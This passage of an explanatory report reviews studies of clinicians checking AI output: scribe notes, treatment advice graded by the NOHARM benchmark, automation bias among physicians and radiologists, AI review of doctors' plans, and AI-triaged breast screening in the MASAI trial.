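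### What clinicians change

At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their AI notes. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no edits. The average share of words changed by individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

These figures are a poor measure of how many errors the physicians caught. In the rating exercise, physicians gave 68% of drafts a perfect score, yet they edited 85% of the notes that had editing data. The two samples were different, but much of the editing was probably about style or extra detail. A correction can also be as small as restoring the missing "null" before "demyelination", whereas a purely stylistic rewrite of a paragraph may change 60 words.

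Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring these figures over time, since a change could be a sign of declining vigilance. But if a physician's edits fall from 20% of words to 2%, the scribe may have improved or the physician may have stopped reading the drafts. To find out which, the hospital would need to audit a sample of signed notes against their recordings.

The type of edit can be more informative. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced passages in AI drafts added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, which suggests that the drafts had been too definite. Fox and colleagues found the same tendency in more serious errors. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

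None of these note studies measured how many errors remained after the clinician signed the note. Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step. In one story Healthwatch collected, a patient who was also a health professional found a misdiagnosis in an AI summary. The service eventually corrected the summary and told the patient the error was a typo.

### Which sentences to check

An error in a message can do harm the same day because no pharmacist or nurse reads the message before it reaches the patient, though the patient may write back and reveal the misunderstanding. Errors in notes do harm later, and they spread when clinicians copy text from one note to another. Fox and colleagues cite research in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. In one of their test consultations, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was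 inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so a later doctor could withhold it because of that record. If other clinicians had copied the allergy into three more notes, the doctor would find it in four notes, all based on the same inaudible answer. Correcting the original would not correct the copies.

The sentences that most need checking are those that someone could act on and that would still read well if they were wrong.

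| Text | Sentence | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Start, stop or change a drug | Prescriptions and allergies in the chart |
| Message | Wait, rest or treat this at home | The patient's own message, and their age, illnesses and drugs |
| Message | Your test result is normal | The result itself |
| Message | Advice about a vaccine | Current guidance |
| Note | An allergy, or no known allergies | The allergy list, and the recording if they differ |
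| Note | A drug and its dose | The prescription issued, or the recording for drugs the patient mentioned |
| Note | A new diagnosis, or a finding that a "no" would reverse | The recording or the original test report |
| Note | An examination finding | The recording, and the clinician's memory of having examined the patient |
| Note | A test or treatment described as done | The order or result in the chart |

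Sympathy, thanks and most background details need only an ordinary read. Software could do some of the other comparisons, such as checking the drugs in a note against the prescriptions issued that day, and show the clinician only the differences.

This approach can't find questions that the draft should have asked but didn't. To catch those, clinicians could read the patient's message before they see the draft, and decide whether it might be urgent and what else they need to know. They have to read the message anyway, so this would add very little work and give them a partly independent view. The software could hide the draft until the clinician has marked the message as urgent or routine. Reading the message first might have helped with the ketoacidosis case, but only for physicians who recognised the signs themselves, so the method would need testing before a clinic relied on it.

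### Why good drafts are hard to proofread

In Asgari and colleagues' notes, about one in 68 sentences contained invented content, and about one in 155 contained a major invention. The average note had 29 sentences, so a doctor would encounter a major invention every five or six notes. Targets were more common in Cymek's laboratory experiment, appearing in one of every ten images, but volunteers working alone still missed more than half of them.

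Incorrect sentences also look like correct ones. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, a patient said the pain "started yesterday". The note gave a calendar date and added that the pain began mid-morning, a detail that makes the note look careful. Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

Clinicians can check a visit note against their own memory of the visit, an advantage that a second nurse checking a dose often lacks. That memory is independent of the recording, but it fades. At Davis, half of the quality ratings took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit. By then the physician may have seen a dozen other patients, and a fluent note could easily replace a vague memory of the conversation. Signing each note before the next patient comes in would help, if the schedule allows it.

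Good drafts can also make people less careful, just as a reliable first reader can make a second reader less careful. Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error.

### Source links and other remedies

Developers can prevent some errors. Asgari and colleagues told the model to mark missing information as unknown, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and include important negative findings. With these instructions, major fabrications in 25 notes fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. They changed several instructions at once, so it isn't clear which helped. Giving the scribe access to the patient's record could prevent invented names, but it could also carry errors from the record into the new note.

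Source links make it quicker to check a sentence. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes AI summaries in which individual phrases link to the passages they came from. In its example, a summary of a medical record mentions an abnormal heart sound, and the reader can go straight to the doctor's original description of a murmur. In an AI visit note, a drug name could link to the moment in the recording when the patient said it. A reader could then check the name in seconds, without searching through a 15-minute consultation.

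A link helps only if the clinician follows it, and the summary has no links for information it leaves out. In the same example, the original record includes a blood pressure of 148/74, which is somewhat high, but the summary omits it. A reader might notice the reading when opening the source to check the heart sound, but not from the summary alone. Links can also give false reassurance if a sentence looks verified just because it has a source, much as the barcode scan falsely reassured Pablo Garcia's nurse.

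Highlighting drug names would be even simpler. It would draw attention to "cetirizine" in a note about a skin cream, but not to a missing drug. A long note could also end up mostly highlighted unless the software marked only what differs from the chart. None of the studies of messages and notes above tested highlighting.

A second AI model can compare the whole note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues summarise their tests of this in a companion paper. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with omissions. Asking the model to list the transcript's facts and look for each one in the note worked better. The more sensitive version of this method caught 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

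Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes have an important omission, the rate Fox and colleagues found in the three scribes' notes. The method would flag about 57 of them and about 52 complete notes. Roughly half of its warnings would be correct, which is much better than most medication alerts, but it would still miss 97 of the incomplete notes. The real figures could be quite different, because the cut-off for raising a flag did not carry over from the test material to the commercial scribes' notes. A hospital would have to reset the cut-off using its own notes, and clinicians would still have to look for omissions themselves.

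## AI treatment advice to doctors

A doctor can compare a visit note with the recording and a drafted message with the patient's chart, but treatment advice has no original to compare it with. If a family doctor asks an AI how to manage a difficult case, the answer is a list of tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up visits. Checking the list requires knowing what it should contain, and doctors often ask the AI because they don't know that.

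Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), measures how much harm AI treatment advice could do. The July 2026 version covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering. It also includes a randomised study of physicians using AI.

### How NOHARM grades a plan

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist answers a primary care doctor's question from the records without seeing the patient. Three physicians picked 149 promising cases from a database of 4,356 and changed details so that nobody could recognise the patients. Specialists then reviewed them, and 100 went into the benchmark, ten from each of ten specialties. To make the 1,000 variants, specialists chose ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that don't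 affect the right treatment. Every model did worse on the variants, so irrelevant details were affecting the advice.

To grade the plans, Wu and colleagues needed a list of good and bad actions for each case. They had eight language models propose actions, then merged duplicates, which left 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

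| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Benefit outweighs harm | Leaving it out: mild at 7, moderate at 8, severe at 9 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 | Harm outweighs benefit | Recommending it: mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If two gave an action a 9 and the third gave it an 8, leaving it out is a moderate error.

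AI grades the treatment plans because 24 systems and 1,100 case descriptions produce more than 26,000 of them. One model splits each plan into separate actions and matches them to the list, and a second model corrects the matches. Wu and colleagues compared the results with 1,410 judgements by three physicians. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.78.

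In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. The stronger of two sample answers advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The weaker one advised giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

### What the advice leaves out

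The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so the best system reduced the number of such cases by about 92%, and the worst by about a third.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are as hard to spot in a treatment plan as in a visit note. If the stronger answer in the melanoma case had left out the instruction to cancel the next dose, every remaining line would still have been correct. A doctor could have looked up each one, found nothing wrong and approved a plan under which the patient might get the drug again.

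To find an omission, a doctor has to compare the advice with a guideline or with their own knowledge. In these cases, the doctor was consulting a specialist and might not have known about the missing item. The doctor also has little reason to suspect an omission when the rest of the plan is correct.

Developers can do something about this. The general models scored higher when Wu and colleagues told them to be thorough. The same instruction made the clinical tools worse, possibly because it interfered with instructions their developers had already written.

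### How 101 physicians used the AI

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 American physicians, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two they could use web search and standard references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The same grader scored all the plans. The score rewards right actions and penalises wrong ones, with a severe error counting 24 times as much as a mild one.

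Physicians scored higher when they were allowed to use AI. But only 72 of the 101 messaged the supplied assistant, sending an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. As a result, physicians with AI help still scored below many of the AI systems alone.

The physicians included appropriate actions that the AI had missed. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, including its mistakes, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the AI's.

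Suppose a case calls for ten actions, and the AI lists eight of them. The doctor alone would think of six, five that the AI listed and one that it missed. If the doctor accepts only one of the AI's three extra suggestions, the final plan has seven actions. That is better than the doctor alone, worse than the AI alone, and two short of the nine they had between them.

Removing an AI's mistaken suggestions doesn't fix its omissions, which is a problem for rules that rely on the doctor to catch errors. A doctor who also removes good suggestions creates new omissions. To make the treatment plan safer, the doctor has to add what the AI missed and have a reason for rejecting each important suggestion.

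Some of the physicians' omissions may have been reasonable, since they were writing plans for a study and a busy doctor may not write down routine advice they would give in person. The physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but they chose to use it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies have also found that doctors underuse AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment with 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them. Seeing the AI's results did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave those results too little weight.

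### When the advice is wrong

It might be acceptable for doctors to ignore some good advice if they also ignored bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.), a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested whether doctors ignore bad advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in the advice offered to half of the physicians for three of the cases.

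Physicians given correct AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice had planted errors in three of the six cases. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. A physician who ignored every planted error would still have lacked the help that the other group received. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't separate them.

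*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who were hard to diagnose. An AI listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. The AI made its own errors; the researchers didn't plant them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't, so many doctors would have made the same mistake without the AI. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance. Overall, seeing the AI's suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62% to 75%. One author works at the company that makes the assistant.

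*Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. An AI wrongly labelled fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a drug, and physicians then treated the patients and saw the results. Most gave more doses to the patients labelled highly sensitive and judged the drug more effective in them, regardless of how reliable they considered the AI. Seeing how the patients responded was not enough to correct the physicians' judgment.

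#### Explanations and citations

Explanations and links to sources can make bad advice more convincing, though they should also make it easier to spot. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

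When the AI was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if the citations didn't seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they did. These numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may also have been more inclined to judge that a citation supported it. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about source links in treatment advice, though they seem an obvious remedy in visit notes. A link to a recording shows what the patient said, but a doctor given a link to a guideline must still decide whether the guideline applies to the patient.

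Misleading AI explanations also made beginners less accurate in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, for which Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students. Correct explanations brought no significant benefit. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit of AI for physicians, and that having the model show more of its reasoning did not solve the problem.

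Specialists may do better at catching AI errors in their own field. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the AI's answers. They identified most of the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the AI made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. All of them were things the AI had added, so the trial provides little evidence about omissions.

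#### Who should answer first

If the doctor settles on a plan before seeing the AI's, comparing the two is closer to an independent check. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

But deferring helps when the AI is usually right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American physicians on written cases. They scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good choice. These scores barely reflect the AI's rare dangerous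 mistakes, so the best order for average accuracy may not be the best one for catching them.

### AI checking the doctor

Hospitals can also reverse the roles by having the doctor make the plan and the AI check it for problems. If the AI misses a problem, the patient still gets the care the doctor planned, whereas a missed error in AI-written advice can introduce a new danger.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this arrangement at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. An earlier version of Penda's tool worked only when someone clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version, AI Consult, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. A green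 tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave the plan unchanged.

The developers first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to withdraw.

The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, and about half of the clinicians were randomly assigned to use the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which visits had involved AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which implies that treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

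Installing the software made little difference at first. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as those without it, whose alerts ran invisibly in the background. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% in the other group. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is from this later period, so it measures the combined effect of the software and the coaching. In the first month, the reduction was only about 4% and could have been due to chance.

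The colours were informative, but a green tick did not mean that the plan was right.

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Some of the errors in green visits may be matters of opinion, because two physicians reviewing the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Even so, a clinician who takes green as approval could miss many real problems. The reviewers saw only the records, so better documentation could look like better care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

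*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the later randomised trial at Penda, followed 9,347 patients for 14 days to test whether they got better. Experts again preferred the records of clinicians with AI, including their treatment plans, but treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. Some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other, so these raw percentages compare different mixes of patients. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible but unproven.

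This trial gave clinicians no incentives to follow the advice, which may partly explain the weaker result. The AI itself cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify using it if the alerts don't take too much of clinicians' time.

An AI checking a doctor's judgement can also be influenced by seeing that judgement first. Everett and colleagues found that all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, but in 48% when it had been given the physician's answer, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. The comparison covered only 58 cases, but it suggests having the AI produce its own plan before it receives the doctor's, then comparing the two.

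### AI checking AI

Hospitals could also have a second AI check the first one's advice before a doctor sees it. Wu and colleagues tried three arrangements: a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or several models answered separately and another combined their answers. The second arrangement is a primed check because the reviewer sees the earlier answer. The third is closer to an independent check.

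A model that overlooks a test once is likely to overlook it again for the same reason. Suppose a model leaves out 10 of every 100 essential actions. It might restore two of them when it reviews its own advice, while a model from another company, with different training, might restore five.

With the same final reviewer and the same number of models, teams that reviewed another company's model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than teams that used self-review. The choice of final reviewer made a larger difference. The small advantage suggests that models from different companies still share many mistakes, or that reviewers often fail to correct mistakes they could have corrected.

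*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that AI judges may also favour their own answers. They may be less reliable on safety questions that depend on context than on objective criteria. An AI reviewer is cheap enough to use on every plan and can look for omissions without fatigue, but a hospital would need to test each pairing of advising AI and reviewing AI with planted errors before relying on it.

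### How far to trust the harm figures

Some of the same doubts apply to NOHARM's grading. Eight language models produced the list of possible actions, so the list could omit an action that all eight overlooked, and no system would lose marks for leaving it out. Physicians reviewed the list, but mainly to confirm that its items were plausible.

The grader is also strict about omissions, and often marks an action as missing when the plan implies it but doesn't state it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. Strict grading probably inflates the number of omissions, while the rule that three physicians must agree lowers the number of severe errors. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out, so the ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

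A benchmark that rewards thoroughness could also encourage unnecessary care. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most language models recommended unnecessary escalation more often than physicians did. The study included older models, such as GPT-4o, but the concern applies to any system trained to leave nothing out. In NOHARM, many wasteful tests fall in the uncertain middle of the scale, where they don't count as harm. The physicians also did not consider cost.

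The cases are also written descriptions of outpatients, so the AI can't examine the patient, search the rest of the record or wait to see what happens. Most of the patients had puzzling conditions but weren't acutely ill, so the figures may not apply to hospital inpatients or to people with a simple sore throat.

Finally, the percentages describe harm that could follow if a doctor carried out the plan exactly and did nothing else. In practice, a doctor may order the missing test at the next visit, or the patient may recover without it, so actual harm can be much less common. In the Kenyan studies, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet in the later trial at the same network, treatment failed within 14 days in only about 2% of patients. But 14 days is too short to reveal the harm from some omissions, such as a missing referral for a suspected cancer.

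## Breast screening where an AI score decides how many doctors read the scan

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, mainly decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that if they disagree or both suspect cancer, a consensus process usually settles whether to recall her.

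The second reading finds few extra cancers for the time it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. They assume a reading speed of 50 scans an hour, so each extra cancer takes about 45 hours of second reading to find.

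Double reading is not always an independent check. Germany requires two independent readings, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict and may be influenced by it.

### One reader or two

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, was a randomised trial at four sites in Skåne. It tested whether an AI score could decide which scans need a second reader. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, only 172 opted out. The imaging system randomly assigned half of the rest to ordinary double reading without AI and half to this procedure:

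1. A commercial program, Transpara, gives the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale is meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score, though in the trial only 7.2% got a 10.
2. One radiologist reads a scan scored 1 to 9, and two read a scan scored 10. If the software fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual.
3. The radiologist sees the score in the worklist and on the screen, then reads the image.
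4. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then switches on marks showing where the software found something suspicious.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the scan to a consensus meeting. For the 1% of scans with the highest scores, the instruction is to recall unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

The riskiest scans therefore had as many readers as before, and nearly all the others had one fewer. The cancers were unevenly spread in Lång and colleagues' interim results, which cover the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column of the table is based on an assumed rate of 50 scans an hour. It includes both readers for a score of 10 and excludes consensus meetings.

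| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | About half an hour |

### What the results measure

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

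| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The researchers made them the main outcome because they are the most direct evidence about missed cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. An increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, is unlikely. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

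Better reading could not prevent every interval cancer. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan. By that estimate, perfect readers would have caught 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group.

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found. It found 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. This difference was statistically significant, but it can make screening look safer than it is. Sensitivity rises when screening finds more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, even if it catches no additional dangerous cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the other 65 would have come to light later or never.

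Finding some of those 65 cancers early probably helped. Hernström and colleagues counted 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less in the AI group, and 21 more invasive cancers of types with a poorer outlook. The AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and some of those women may have had treatment they didn't need. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because they should find fewer cancers if the extra ones were caught early.

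The number of false alarms matters because a programme can always find more cancers by recalling more women. Here, false alarms rose by only seven, and 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups got a normal result. The 44% cut in workload refers to the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings. Nobody timed the readings, but at 50 an hour, 48,444 fewer would save about 970 hours.

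The trial tested the whole procedure, so its results can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of dropping the second reader. A third group, with AI support and two readers for every scan, would have shown how much the second reader still added. The trial also compared the procedure with Skåne's primed double reading, and two radiologists working independently might have been harder to match.

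Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. Results from other countries are similar but come from weaker study designs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and reading workload fell by a third. Because the Danish figures come from a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed to them.

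### Seeing the score first

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI score before they read the scan, so it could influence even the single reading. Lång and colleagues chose this design because they expected a high score to make radiologists miss fewer cancers and a low score to make them raise fewer false alarms.

The radiologists recalled only 39% of the scans in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall them. Lång and colleagues conclude that harmful automation bias was unlikely because false alarms did not increase. That argument covers only scores that were too high. A score that is too low does harm by reassuring the reader, who then misses a cancer. The total number of interval cancers did not rise, but fewer misses among high-scoring scans could hide extra misses among low-scoring ones.

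The AI's marks were better timed than its score because they appeared only after the radiologist had searched the image. Scans scored 1 to 7 had no marks, so a radiologist who searched less carefully after seeing a score of 2 got no later prompt to look again.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that deliberately wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Those with moderate experience were correct 81.3% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 24.8% when it was wrong. This was almost as low as the inexperienced radiologists' score, so moderate experience gave very little protection. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a scan look worse than it was. As in the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT's advice, nobody worked without suggestions, so the gap between the two figures includes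 the help of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as having one. On those scans, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Long experience protected these readers much better than it did the mammogram readers. But there were only 30 readings per group, and the result concerns false alarms, not missed disease.

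If the radiologist commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, a disagreement can expose a mistake by either. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that worked this way. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the scan to the consensus meeting even if both had cleared it. In MASAI, when a low score sways the radiologist, the radiologist and the AI agree, so nobody checks the scan again.

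However, radiologists who read independently of the AI did not clearly find more cancers. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that different software, or showing radiologists the AI's findings while they read, might explain the gap. The study designs differ too much to know whether they are right. Still, being swayed by an accurate score plausibly helps on average, just as physicians scored slightly higher on written cases when the AI answered first. But it also makes the reader less able to catch the AI's rare mistakes.

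Radiologists who rate a scan before seeing the AI's assessment can still be influenced by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their own. They changed ratings about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves as because it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A programme should therefore record the first rating before showing the AI's, so that it can later check which changes were improvements.

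Another idea is to tell radiologists how reliable each AI reading is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports conference results for such a system. It was associated with 93% sensitivity, and 94.6% of its normal results were correct. In ordinary screening, calling every scan normal would be correct more than 99% of the time, so the test scans must have contained far more cancer than usual. The figures measure accuracy, not whether radiologists resist a wrong score.

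### Scans that no doctor reads

MASAI's interim figures are an obvious argument for leaving low-scoring scans unread. If nobody had read the scans scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed 6 of the 244 cancers (2.5%).

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms that produced a similar figure. Sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

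Counting interval cancers greatly increases the number of cancers with low scores. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reported scores of 7 or less for 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening in its sample and for 109 of the 305 interval cancers. Human readers had also missed those 109, so removing the readers would not have changed the outcome for these women. It would change how people see the miss, because a woman could truthfully say that no doctor had looked at her scan.

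A programme in Córdoba, Spain, tested this approach on 31,301 women. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes how the AI strategy classed low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer. Since an unread scan can't lead to a recall, the increase must have come from the scans that radiologists read. The higher detection rate likewise reflects AI support on the riskier scans and doesn't show that the unread ones were free of cancer.

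A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites will test AI in place of the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

The case for leaving scans unread rests partly on that shortage and partly on how poorly people spot rare targets. A radiologist reading only low-scoring scans would find one cancer in about 5,000. In *AI Reads First*, a physician's commentary, Blackstone (2026) replies to two Philadelphia radiologists who want AI to take over paperwork and leave image reading to people. Blackstone objects that cancers have been missed in image reading, never because of paperwork.

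*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist. Lång and colleagues point to unsettled legal and ethical questions about AI working alone. Among the interim scans scored 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls were made because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump. The score is based on the image and does not account for reported symptoms, so even if AI read these scans alone, someone would still have to act on them.

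Monitoring would also be hard. Suppose a programme leaves 100,000 low-scoring scans unread, and a radiologist would have found 20 cancers among them. An audit of a random one in ten of those scans would find about two. If a software fault doubled the missed cancers to 40, the audit would find about four, and the difference could easily be chance. Interval cancers would reveal the problem only after a year or two. A change in the share of scans at each score would show up much sooner, but it wouldn't identify the women whose cancers the software had missed.

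### Why breast screening is an unusual case

The MASAI trial could use risk to decide how many doctors read each scan because the AI score separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones. Screening found cancer more than 350 times as often in scans scored 10 as in scans scored 1 to 7. Few other AI outputs come with a comparable indicator of risk. One chatbot, for example, gave blanket statements of uncertainty about antibiotic doses.

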